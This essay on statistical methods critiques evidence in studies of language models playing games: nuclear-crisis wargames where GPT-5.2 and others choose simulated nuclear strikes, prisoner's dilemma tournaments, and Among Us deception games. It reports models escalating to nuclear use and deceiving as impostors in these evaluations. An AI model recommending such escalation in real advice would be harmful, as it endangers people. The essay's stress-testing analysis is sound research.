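The benchmark also shows how to avoid confounding. The researchers asked the same questions with and without added sentences, one calling the threat existential and another proposing a strategic nuclear strike. With the added sentences, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear threats or nuclear use 17.0% of the time, up from 12.8%. The 95% interval for the increase is 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and the increase remains significant after correcting for the analysis's 24 comparisons (p = 0.032).

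This analysis uses the scenario as its unit of analysis, so the 29,579 valid answers from GPT-5.2 don't each count as an independent observation. Each of the 76 scenarios has equal weight, however many questions came from it, and the permutation test swaps labels only within a scenario. With this design, the researchers could detect a change of four percentage points, whereas a change of 75 points was barely detectable with Payne's. The researchers never added the existential threat without a proposed strike, so the two are confounded, and they say they can't identify the threat's separate effect.

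Nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's answers to the escalation questions, and GPT-5.2 recommended it less than once in 10,000 answers. In Payne's tournament, the same model crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in nine of its 12 games against rivals. The two results are compatible because the studies' setups differ. The model gives advice once in the benchmark and has no opponent, while in the tournament it makes a decision every turn, gains territory by escalating further than its rival, and counts as having used nuclear weapons if it crosses the threshold even once.

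## Counting turns and models instead of games in the same tournament

The 21 games, each a nuclear crisis, lasted 329 turns in total, and both sides act on every turn, so they produced 658 actions. Payne also counted 285 conditional threats, in which a model announced what it would do if its opponent took some further step, and 268 nuclear-level actions after which he could observe the opponent's next move. Several of his findings use these larger numbers. Events within the same game are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent events would.

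### Why 329 turns are not 329 observations

Each turn in the simulation depends on earlier ones. Before every move, each model's prompt lists what its opponent announced and did on the last five turns. If the opponent once took a nuclear-level action after announcing something much milder, a reminder can stay in the prompt for ten turns or more. Territory and military losses carry over too. One surprise attack on turn 5 can therefore shape both sides' choices for the rest of the game.

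Long games supply most of the turns. The nine games without a deadline account for about 59% of them, and two 40-turn games alone make up 24%.

The effect is clearest for GPT-5.2. Each model forecasts its opponent's next action on every turn. All three models played the same number of games, but GPT-5.2 made about 280 forecasts, compared with about 190 by Claude and about 180 by Gemini. Eighty of GPT-5.2's forecasts come from one game, in which it played against itself for 40 turns.

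Counting turns instead of games affects the averages as well as their precision. When GPT-5.2 holds back, the game tends to last longer, which adds more turns in which it holds back. An average over turns therefore makes it look more cautious than an average over games. Each rung of the escalation ladder has a value that the models can't see, such as 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The average value of GPT-5.2's actions was 78 in open-ended games and 200 in deadline games. If its deadline games were typical in length, its overall average is about 117 when every turn counts equally and about 153 when every game does.

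### 241 threats from one model

Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 conditional threats (27%), and Payne concludes that threats failed more often than they succeeded. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats, Claude made 34, and Gemini made 10, so the overall rate mostly reflects how GPT-5.2's opponents responded.

The 241 threats came from about 13 games, or 18.5 per game. If the correlation ρ between outcomes in the same game is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 17.5 × 0.2 = 4.5, and the 241 threats carry about as much information as 53 independent ones. The 95% interval around a 27% success rate widens from roughly 21–33% to 15–39%.

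Even 53 is probably too high for that value of ρ, because the number of threats varied so much between games. If GPT-5.2 made threats at the same rate throughout, its game against itself contributed about 69 of the 241. For unequal groups, a more accurate formula replaces the average group size with Σm²/Σm, where m is the number of threats in each game. This raises the group size used in the formula from 18.5 to about 30 and lowers the effective sample size to about 35.

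The true ρ is unknown. If every game had the same number of threats, the threats would carry as much information as 128 independent ones with ρ = 0.05, but only 25 with ρ = 0.5. The correlation could also be negative, since an opponent that has just de-escalated has less room to do so again on the next turn. Payne has published his code and full results, so anyone could estimate ρ by checking whether the de-escalation rate varies more from game to game than expected by chance. Resampling whole games would give a confidence interval without estimating ρ.

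The more basic problem is that the 27% has no baseline, which a wider interval doesn't fix. If GPT-5.2 made at most one threat per turn, it made one on about 86% of its turns. The de-escalation rate after its threats is then nearly the same thing as the rate over all turns against it, and only about 40 turns remain for measuring how often opponents de-escalate when it doesn't threaten them.

Claude's record allows a better comparison because Claude made threats on only about 18% of its turns. Opponents de-escalated after 29% of those threats. If they de-escalated after 20% of Claude's other turns, the threats may have helped, but if they did so after 40%, the threats may have backfired. Payne's paper does not give the rate for turns without threats. Even with that rate, the comparison would be difficult, because a model may save its threats for opponents that are already escalating.

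### Four retreats after 28 nuclear strikes

The 268 nuclear-level actions include signals and threats as well as strikes. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of them. For actions at or above the rung for a limited nuclear strike, the paper's main text gives a rate of 18%, but an appendix table gives 14% (4 out of 28).

| Model that acted | Actions | Opponent de-escalated | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
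|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12 | 1 | 8% | 0.2% to 38% |
| Gemini | 9 | 1 | 11% | 0.3% to 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 4% to 71% |
| All three | 28 | 4 | 14% | 4% to 33% |

Payne doesn't explain the difference between 18% and 14%. Five out of 28 is 18% and four is 14%, so the two figures may differ by a single event. For comebacks, the appendix gives 8 of 21 games (38%) in a table but "twelve games (35%)" in the text, and 12 is 35% of 34, not of 21. These discrepancies don't change the main findings, but they show how much reclassifying a few events can change a percentage. Jacobs's article for the technology site TechSpot, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, repeats the 18%, the 21 games and the 329 turns, but not the number of actions behind the percentage.

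Payne writes that GPT-5.2's nuclear actions were more effective than the other models', possibly because its earlier restraint made them unexpected. Across all the models, 4 of 28 nuclear actions produced a retreat. At that rate, GPT-5.2's seven actions would produce one retreat on average, and they produced two. Fisher's exact test comparing its 2 out of 7 with the other models' 2 out of 21 gives p = 0.25, so the difference may be due to chance.

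Clustering is a smaller problem here than with the threats, because the 20 games with tactical nuclear use had only 28 such actions, or 1.4 per game. But 28 is a very small sample. The data still suggest that opponents rarely backed down after such an action, since the upper end of the interval is 33%. However, backing down means losing territory under the simulation's rules, so this isn't evidence that nuclear strikes fail to deter in general.

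### Correlations across three models

Payne also makes claims about the models themselves. He writes that prediction accuracy "correlates with outcomes", and that the rise in GPT-5.2's credibility "directly correlates" with its change in behaviour. He calculates no correlation coefficients, but his tables contain the numbers needed to calculate them. In the table below, forecast error is the average distance between predicted and actual actions on the ladder's hidden scale. Credibility is the share of ratings in which opponents judged the model highly credible in following through on its threats. The last two columns show the change from open-ended to deadline games.

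| Model | Wins | Forecast error | Games reaching strategic threats | Change in credibility (points) | Change in average action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8 | 85 | 64% | +1 | +11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 97 | 36% | +24 | +122 |
| Gemini | 4 | 149 | 29% | −8 | −3 |

Wins differ from their average by 2, 0 and −2, and forecast errors differ from theirs by −25.3, −13.3 and 38.7. Multiplying the pairs and adding them gives −128, so

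r = −128 / √(8 × 2,315) = −0.94.

With only three points, the p-value is the angle whose cosine is the correlation, divided by 90 degrees. For a correlation of 0.94, that angle is about 20 degrees, so p = 0.22. Two unrelated measurements of three models would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, more than a fifth of the time.

For the changes in credibility and average action, r is 0.985, the angle is about 10 degrees and p = 0.11. Most of that correlation comes from GPT-5.2, which changed a lot on both measures while the other two models changed little. The measures also overlap, because opponents judge a model's credibility partly by whether it acts on its threats.

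Comparing the models' ranks doesn't produce a significant result. The best forecaster won most often and the worst won least often, but with only three models, even a perfect match between the two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 1/3.

The paper measures many other traits, so it is easy to find one that matches the order of wins. The share of games in which a model reached strategic nuclear threats also follows that order, with r = 0.94 and p = 0.21. With only three data points, the tournament supports "models that threaten more win more" just as well as "models that forecast better win more". If ten traits were unrelated to each other and to winning, there would still be a 98% chance that at least one ranked the three models in exactly the order of their wins or its reverse.

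The problem with long games also affects the forecast errors. GPT-5.2's average of 97 includes the 80 forecasts from its game against itself, where neither side went beyond nuclear signalling and large errors were unlikely. If the average error in that game was 30 points, GPT-5.2's average in its other games was about 124. Using 124 would change r to −0.99 and p to 0.08. The correlation therefore depends a good deal on how one game is treated, although here leaving that game out would strengthen it.

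A more useful test would count how often the side that forecast better in a game also won it, across the 18 games between different models. If forecasting made no difference, the better forecaster would win about half the time, and 14 wins out of 18 would be significant. The published data should be enough to run this test. A positive result would not show whether good forecasts produce wins or whether a losing opponent becomes easier to predict.

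### Credibility and escalation in three games

The abstract's claim that mutual credibility accelerated conflict rests mainly on three games between copies of the same model.

| Players | Credibility | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | High on both sides | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High on both sides | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low on both sides | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

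The two games with high credibility lasted 7 and 40 turns. Claude's and Gemini's games differ in credibility but were much closer in length.

No result from these three games could have been convincing. Even a perfect pattern would have a p-value of at least 1/3, because any of the three could have been the game with low credibility. The scenarios also differed, with Claude playing itself in a power transition and GPT-5.2 playing itself in the alliance scenario. Neither of those games had a deadline, but Gemini's did. The record of Gemini's game is uncertain, because the table gives it nine turns but a footnote quotes Gemini on turn 16 of a game against itself. An error in that entry would affect a third of the data, since each model has only one game.

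Payne's more modest argument, which doesn't depend on these three games, is that opponents expected GPT-5.2 to show restraint in open-ended games and so escalated against it. This plausibly explains its four losses to rivals in those games, and the opponents' written reasoning sometimes supports this explanation. It shows that credible passivity can invite aggression, which is narrower than the abstract's claim about mutual credibility. Playing each model against itself ten times in each scenario would test the broader claim.

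### Nearly 32,000 decisions from seven tournaments

Payne presents the nuclear study as an extension of an earlier, much larger one. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play the iterated prisoner's dilemma and analysed 31,949 decisions. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the game ends with a fixed probability that the models know.

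A typical tournament began with 24 players, two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. Every player met every other once, making 276 games. Extra copies of the strategies that scored well then replaced some copies of weaker ones, and the new population played again. A tournament consisted of five such phases.

The study's seven tournaments comprised 9,230 games, many of them between hand-written strategies that made no language-model decisions. One tournament, with three language models and more copies of each, supplied 39% of the decisions. The study used five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded. Its core design combined each of two generations of models with either a 10% or a 25% chance of the game ending after each round, and ran each of the four combinations once.

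Some findings remain well supported under this count. When the chance of ending was 75%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its decisions and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 95.7%. Games with that rule last 1.3 rounds on average, so most decisions come from different games. GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions, but even if its choices within each game were identical, they would be equivalent to about 145 independent ones. The two models clearly behaved differently under these instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave every model the same prompt, so their results don't show whether rewording it would change this.

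OpenAI's model also cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments. Counting each tournament as one observation, the probability that the same company's model would cooperate more in all seven is 2/128, or 0.016, if each company's model is equally likely to do so in each tournament. That is good evidence about the models tested. But the seven tournaments included only two pairs of OpenAI and Google models, which is too few to show that one company's models are generally more cooperative.

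The evidence about evolutionary success is much thinner, because each tournament was run only once and gives one final population. With the newer models and a 10% chance of ending, OpenAI's model finished with three copies and Google's Gemini with two. Gemini finished ahead in a variant that put a random player back into the population after every phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this further evidence that Gemini plays more flexibly. They report its lead as four copies to two, but their population table shows three to two.

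The two tournaments also give a rough idea of how much chance matters. Their first phases had the same 24 players and the same rules. By the second phase of one tournament, a hand-written strategy called Bayesian had grown from two copies to four, and Gemini had two. In the other, Bayesian still had two copies and Gemini had three. The added random player could explain only part of these differences. The rules magnify small differences in score because they square each strategy's score relative to the average and then round to whole copies. GPT-4o mini disappeared from the 75% tournament although its average score of 2.171 points per move was close to Gemini's 2.207.

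Some claims rest on far fewer than 32,000 observations, even when each decision is counted separately. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that GPT-4o mini reasoned less about how long the game would last as the game became more likely to end soon. Two other models coded a sample of its written reasoning, and the share that mentioned the time horizon fell from 58% to 43% to 30%. The last figure is 3 out of 10, and its 95% interval of 7% to 65% includes both of the others.

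Later studies have used more models and more decisions. *Do LLMs Possess Strategic Intelligence?* covers 12 language models from four providers in similar tournaments. A correlation across 12 models needs an r of about 0.58 to be significant, compared with 0.997 across three, though models from the same company may be too alike to count as separate observations. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. That many decisions can make estimates of each model's behaviour very precise, but a correlation across the seven models would still need an r of about 0.75 to be significant.

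### What turns and written reasoning can still show

Payne could reply that all this misses the purpose of his study. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), the post introducing it, he wrote that he wanted to understand what the models did and why. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, and he sees this "machine psychology" as more valuable than the results of the games.

A single turn is enough to show that a model can do something. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, so we know it can, however small the sample. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) similarly argues that wargames can expose failures in a stress test but can't establish that a system is safe for consequential use.

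Turn-level data can also describe a model's style, as long as the way the turns are sorted doesn't create the pattern. Payne reports that Claude matched its announcements on 84% of its low-level actions but exceeded them on 70% of mid-level and 60% of high-level ones. He interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. But he sorted the turns by what Claude did. A very aggressive action is more likely to exceed its announcement than to fall short, so even random mismatches would produce some of this pattern. Sorting the turns by what Claude announced would be a fairer test. If Claude then exceeded its more serious announcements in nearly every game, 13 games would be enough to establish the habit.

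The written reasoning is harder to use as evidence of causes. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that a model uses this reasoning to reach its decision rather than adding it afterwards, because the model writes its reasons before choosing a move and the two are closely related. In one of their examples, from the 75% tournament, Gemini wrote that it expected a game to last four rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33, and then cooperated, which it almost never did there. The mistake could explain the choice, but an existing inclination to cooperate could have produced both. An experiment could separate these explanations by inserting the wrong number into the reasoning of many games and checking whether cooperation rises.

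GPT-5.2's reasoning in the nuclear tournament suggests a similar experiment. On the last turn of a resource race it was losing, it wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" and chose a limited nuclear strike. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of such escalation is still unknown. GPT-5.2's explanation suggests that it escalated because it expected certain defeat, not because of the deadline. If so, it should escalate near a deadline when it is behind but not when it is ahead. Researchers could test this by starting the same crisis one turn before the deadline with different territorial balances.

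## A correlation between talking more and losing in 640 Among Us games

The problem with a tournament of many more games is that even a tiny effect can reach statistical significance. In *Among Them*, Idziejczak, Korzavatykh and colleagues (2025) had eight language models play 640 games of a text version of Among Us, a party game about finding a hidden killer. They report in the abstract that longer outputs were "negatively correlated with the number of games won".

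Each game has four crewmates and one impostor. They move between 14 locations, where the crewmates work on tasks and the impostor tries to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to remove. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks, vote out the impostor or survive for 40 rounds. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

In each game, one model played the impostor and one played all four crewmates. Every pair of models played 20 games, with each model as the impostor in ten, and every model also played ten games against itself. Impostors won 252 of the 640 games (39.4%). The models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), for example, tests persuasion with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

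The table adds up the win rates the paper gives for each pairing. It also shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model produced, which the paper reports for only four models.

| Model | Wins as impostor (of 80) | Wins as crewmates (of 80) | Total wins | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41 | 59 | 100 | 11.5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38 | 52 | 90 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 55 | 90 | – |
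| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 23 | 64 | 87 | 2.2 million |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 31 | 45 | 76 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 46 | 75 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 37 | 62 | 12.8 million |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 30 | 60 | 10.9 million |

Idziejczak and colleagues write that Haiku won 100 of its 150 games, or 67%. But ten of those games were against itself, so it was certain to win them. Against other models it won 90 of 140, or 64%. The average model wins 53% of its games by the paper's count.

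### What a correlation of −0.070 amounts to

The correlation between a player's output tokens and winning was −0.070 (p = 0.012). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that a linear relation with the other accounts for. The square here is 0.0049, so the number of tokens accounts for about 0.5% of the variance in who won.

Suppose half of the players were talkative and half were quiet. A correlation of −0.070 would mean that the talkative half won 46.5% of the time and the quiet half 53.5%. Knowing only a player's group, someone could guess whether it won only slightly more accurately than by flipping a coin.

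The p-value is small because there are 1,280 records, enough to make any correlation beyond 0.055 in either direction significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to −0.02, so if the calculation's assumptions held, the correlation would probably be real but account for at most 1.5% of the variance. The abstract gives the direction of the correlation but not its size.

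Token counts may not measure talk very well either. Each player's program has one part for planning and acting, one for discussion and one for voting, and all three track token use. The total, which the paper calls "chatter", therefore probably includes a lot of private planning that no other player saw.

### One game, two opposite results

The paper describes the tokens as "per player" but does not say how many records went into the correlation. The p-value makes it possible to work this out. For n independent records, the test statistic is

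t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²).

| Unit of analysis | Records | p-value for r = −0.070 |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 640 | 0.077 |
| Side in a game | 1,280 | 0.012 |
| Individual player | 3,200 | 0.00007 |

A sample size of 1,280 gives the published value, and rounding allows only a range of about 1,250 to 1,320. So the "player" here is almost certainly one side in one game, and the test treated the two sides as independent.

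The two sides' results in a game aren't independent, because whenever one side wins the other loses. Biologists who study fights between animals have the same difficulty. *Breeding‐Related Changes in Social Interactions Among Female Vulturine Guineafowl* notes that such data have two individuals "but only one outcome". Its analysis uses one row per encounter, with a randomly chosen focal bird, and accounts for the identity of both birds.

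It might seem that the mirrored results halve the amount of evidence, which would raise p to 0.077. That would be too harsh, because each game still provides two separate token counts. Cameron and Miller (2025), in *Spatially Correlated Data*, give a version of the design effect that suits a relation between two quantities. It multiplies the variance by roughly

1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵤ,

where m is the size of the group, ρₓ is how alike the token counts are within a group, and ρᵤ is how alike the results are after allowing for tokens. The two results in a game are opposites, so m is 2, ρᵤ is about −1 and the factor becomes 1 − ρₓ.

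Long games probably make both sides produce more tokens. If the two counts have a correlation of 0.3, the true variance is 30% smaller than the published test assumed, and p falls to about 0.003. If one side instead tends to produce fewer tokens when the other produces more, with a correlation of −0.3, p rises to about 0.03. Mirrored results alone could make the published p-value too large or too small, but they probably don't overturn the finding.

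### Eight models with 160 records each

The larger problem is that the 1,280 records come from only eight models. Llama 3.1 8B produced almost six times as many tokens as Gemini Pro and won far less often. But it is a much weaker model in general, and it might have lost just as often if it had produced fewer tokens.

Suppose a talkative model wins 40% of its games and a quiet one wins 60%, however much either talks in a given game. Pooling their games gives a negative correlation between talking and winning, although neither model could improve its chances by talking less. This is confounding, as with the deadlines in the nuclear tournament, but here the model's identity is mixed up with how much it talks.

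*Fighting for independence* describes the same mistake in a study that compared large crickets with and without antennae. Each group had five large crickets, and each of them fought 20 small ones. The large crickets with antennae won 73 of their 100 fights and those without won 58, a significant difference by Fisher's exact test. But each group's 100 fights depended on the fighting ability of only five large crickets.

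Differences between the models could produce the whole −0.070, even though only 2.8% of the variance in results lies between models. The square root of that share is 0.166, so if each model produced the same number of tokens in every game, the pooled correlation would be 0.166 times the correlation across the eight models. A correlation of −0.42 across the models would then be enough to produce the published result. With eight data points, r = −0.42 has p = 0.30.

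A model's token count actually varies from game to game, so the correlation across models would have to be stronger to account for the −0.070. If half of the variance in tokens came from differences between models, the correlation would have to be −0.60 (p = 0.12). The published totals allow a rough check. The paper gives them only for the top three models and the lowest, so the other four must each have produced between 2.2 and 10.9 million tokens. Depending on their totals, the correlation between total tokens and total wins is anywhere from about −0.54 to just below zero. Differences between models could therefore account for nearly all of the −0.070 or almost none of it.

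The four known totals show how much the correlation depends on individual models. Haiku produced the second-most tokens and won the most games. Gemini Pro, which talked the least by far, won the most games of any model as crewmate and the fewest as impostor. These results make it hard to draw a general rule about talking.

One could keep all 1,280 records and widen the standard error to account for grouping by model. In Cameron and Miller's formula, m is 160, and the win totals suggest that ρᵤ is about 0.025. If ρₓ is 0.5, the variance is three times that used in the published test, and p rises from 0.012 to about 0.15.

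Clustered standard errors make this kind of correction automatically. But *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015) recommends them when the number of groups is large, and eight is a small number. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) warns that no method gives reliable results in every case.

### Impostors and crewmates

Roles are a second confounder. Crewmates won 60.6% of the games and impostors 39.4%, so the correlation between being a crewmate and winning is 0.21, three times the size of the correlation between tokens and winning. If the correlation between being an impostor and producing more tokens were 0.33, this alone would give a correlation of −0.070 between tokens and winning. Impostors could easily have higher token counts if the crewmates' tokens are averaged over all four of them, because a dead crewmate presumably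 stops producing text while the impostor continues.

GPT-4o shows how role, model and game length can combine. As impostor, it spent 76% of its rounds pretending to do tasks, and its games often reached the 40-round limit, which counts as a crewmate win. It would have produced many tokens in those games because they were long, but it lost them because it didn't kill enough crewmates, so talking less would not have helped.

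The same concerns apply to a stronger correlation in the paper. A language model labelled sentences in the discussions using a list of 25 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic or shifting the burden of proof. Players who used these techniques more won less often (r = −0.237, p < 0.001). This accounts for 5.6% of the variance, over ten times as much as the number of tokens does.

Role alone could produce a correlation of at most 0.21. The 16 combinations of model and role account for about 9% of the variance in results, so role and model together could produce a correlation of up to 0.30 even if persuasive phrases had no effect within any combination. The labels are also noisy. In a sample of 11 games, their agreement with human labels was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

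### Comparing each model with itself

A better analysis would test whether each model wins less often in the games where it talks more than it usually does. This means subtracting each model's average token count and average result from its values in each game, then correlating what remains. The subtraction removes average differences between models, so a weak model that always talks a lot can no longer create a correlation.

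Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe this method for experiments that measure the same people several times. In one of their invented examples, each of ten people provides five pairs of measurements. The correlation within people is 0.96, but the correlation between people's averages is 0.13. The correlation within people can also be the weaker of the two, and the two can have opposite signs.

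For Among Them, the subtraction should use a separate average for each model in each role. This would reduce precision only slightly, since it means estimating 16 averages from 1,280 records. The two records from each game would still have opposite results, so the analysis should still use one row per game, with the impostor's and the crewmates' token counts in separate columns.

The 80 games in which a model played itself offer a simpler check because both sides are the same model. But they provide only 160 records, so a correlation would need to be about 0.155 to be significant, and one as small as 0.070 would probably go undetected.

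The published data may not be enough for the full test. The description of the public dataset, *Persuasion annotated dialogs of LLM agents from the Among Them framework* (2025), mentions labelled dialogue but no token counts. Idziejczak and colleagues also put the games online with their dialogue and results, so a researcher could instead count the words spoken in each discussion, which is arguably a better measure of talk than tokens.

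Even a clear correlation within models would not show whether talking more causes a player to lose. A player under suspicion has to defend itself, so it may talk more because it is losing. To find out, researchers would have to change how much players talk.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested the effect of length outside of games by changing the maximum length of the arguments one model used to persuade another. Longer arguments generally persuaded more, especially on objective questions, though the gain wasn't steady and very long ones could do worse. This is the opposite of the Among Us result. Both could be right, since a long argument about a factual question contains more evidence, while a long alibi gives the other players more to challenge.

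Another option is to limit response length for every player. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) did this in Werewolf, a similar game of hidden roles. Models that scored as more persuasive on a separate test won 40% to 51% of their games, while more compliant ones won 54% to 57%. The limit makes talkativeness a less likely explanation for the difference, although models can still vary in how much they say within it. Each rate comes from 72 games, so the best of the persuasive models won 37 games, two fewer than the worst of the compliant ones.

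### The best impostor of eight

Haiku won 41 of its 80 games as impostor, or 51.3%, against an average of 39.4% for all models. The standard error of a win rate around that average is

√(0.394 × 0.606 / 80) = 0.055,

so Haiku finished about 2.2 standard errors above the average. For a model that someone had named before the tournament, this would be fairly good evidence of above-average skill. If the 252 impostor wins had fallen at random among the 640 games, a particular model would have received 41 or more only about 1.5% of the time.

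But nobody singled out Haiku in advance, and it drew attention because it came first. Under the same random assignment, at least one of the eight models would get 41 or more wins about 11% of the time.

Haiku's lead over the next-best impostor, Llama 3.1 405B, is weaker still. Llama won 38 games, and Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.75 for the difference. Idziejczak and colleagues write that Haiku "outperforms all other models" as impostor, which is true of the score but is little help in predicting which model would win a second tournament.

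The variance of the eight impostor totals is 38, and chance alone would give about 19, which suggests that luck accounts for roughly half of the spread. A sensible guess for Haiku's true win rate as impostor is therefore halfway between its observed rate and the average, or about 45%. This correction is rough because eight models give a poor estimate of the variance.

The evidence that models differ in performance is much stronger for crewmates than for impostors. Testing all eight impostor records together gives p = 0.05, while the same test on the crewmate records gives p below one in a million. Gemini Pro's 64 wins are 3.5 standard errors above the crewmate average, and at least one model would do that well by chance in only about one tournament in 1,000. GPT-4o's 30 wins are more than four standard errors below the average.

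A large enough difference between impostors is also significant even when the winner is singled out for having the highest score. *Carrot-Parsnip*, a smaller tournament in a similar game, used the same format with five models and 250 games. Grok 4.1 Fast won 39 of its 50 games as the deceiver, and the other four won between 11 and 16. Grok's score is about six standard errors above the average, so choosing the highest of five scores hardly affects its significance.

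### Small against large models

Idziejczak and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families and found no significant difference by size (p = 0.991). They conclude in the abstract that larger models "do not provide any persuasion advantage over smaller models". A p-value close to 1 does not prove that two groups are equal, and here large differences in opposite directions cancelled each other out.

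| Family | Smaller model's wins | Larger model's wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Claude | 100 | 75 | +25 |
| Gemini | 76 | 87 | −11 |
| Llama | 62 | 90 | −28 |
| All four | 328 | 312 | +16 |

If the two models in a family were equally strong, the difference between their totals would have a standard error of about nine wins. The differences for GPT, Claude and Llama are therefore about three standard errors from zero, and each remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. The smaller model won more games in two of these three families.

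The paper used the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the differences between pairs by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones have the higher ranks. Applied to the four families, the test gives p = 0.875, not the reported 0.991, so the paper must have divided the games more finely, in a way it doesn't describe. This gives more pairs, but they still come from only four families. With one pair per family, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, so the test could not have reached significance even if the larger model had won more games in every family.

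Across the four families, the smaller models won an average of four more games than the larger ones, or 2.5 percentage points. If each family is treated as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from 25 points in favour of the larger models to 30 points in favour of the smaller ones. With only four families, the data are compatible with a large advantage for either size.

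Models within a family also differ in more than size. Companies may train their smaller models differently, and some of the larger models in this tournament lost games because of particular habits. GPT-4o stalled, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet revealed that it was the impostor in 23 games, for instance by writing so before giving its alibi. The crewmates often failed to notice, but a habit like that is weak evidence of how size affects persuasion.

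Later work also suggests that the effect of size depends on the model family and the setting. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) found that larger models were more persuasive overall, but mostly in groups of copies of one model. In mixed groups, the general advantage disappeared. Smaller Gemma and Llama models had at least as much influence as larger ones, while smaller Qwen models had little influence on larger ones. *Among Us*, a later study of the game by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, covers 18 models, which would allow a better test of size, though a correlation would still have to reach about 0.47 to be significant.

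## 697 comparisons between models and no significant result

The Among Us tournament had enough records to make a tiny correlation significant. But if a researcher divides results into many small comparisons, even the largest possible difference may not reach significance. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 697 comparisons between language models playing simple video games, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

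The benchmark presents each video game as a grid of text characters with the rules in plain English, and the model chooses one move at a time. Li and colleagues picked six of its 118 games, with five levels each. Nine models played each of the 30 levels five times without seeing their earlier moves, for 1,350 runs (a *run* is one play-through of one level). Six of the models played another 900 runs with a prompt that included recent moves.

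The table shows how many of its 25 runs each model won in each game without that history. No model won a run of the sixth game, Boulderdash.

| Model | Aliens | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Total (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20 | 24 | 1 | 17 | 19 | 81 |
| o3-mini | 20 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 18 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 14 | 16 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 23 |
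| DeepSeek-Chat | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by these totals, the models don't seem equally good. But Li and colleagues compared them two at a time on each level, using Fisher's exact test with five runs per model. Comparing every pair on every level would take 1,530 tests. They ran 697, apparently leaving out pairs in which neither model won.

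### Correcting for 697 tests

If the models were all equally good and the p-values were exact, about 5% of the 697 tests, or 35, would be significant by chance. This is the *multiple comparisons* problem. The expected number is smaller here because Fisher's test can produce only a few different p-values from ten runs.

| Wins out of five for each model | Two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 0.0079 |
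| 5 and 1, or 4 and 0 | 0.048 |
| 5 and 2, or 3 and 0 | 0.17 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.21 |

Two models that each have a true win rate of 50% would get one of the significant results in the top two rows only 2.1% of the time, or about 15 false positives in 697 tests. If the true win rate were 20%, there would be about three.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05/697, or about 0.000072, to count as significant. The chance of at least one false positive, called the *family-wise error rate*, is at most the sum of the chances for the separate tests, so it stays at or below 5% even if the tests are related.

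Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal. Their *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, with the share counted as zero when no result is declared significant. Controlling this rate suits a researcher who wants a list of differences and can tolerate a few wrong entries. Controlling the family-wise rate is better when a single false positive would spoil the conclusion, as when choosing the best model.

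The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the false discovery rate to allow, q, usually 5%.
2. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the p-value in position i with the limit q × i/m.
4. Find the last position where the p-value is within its limit, and declare that result and all those before it significant.

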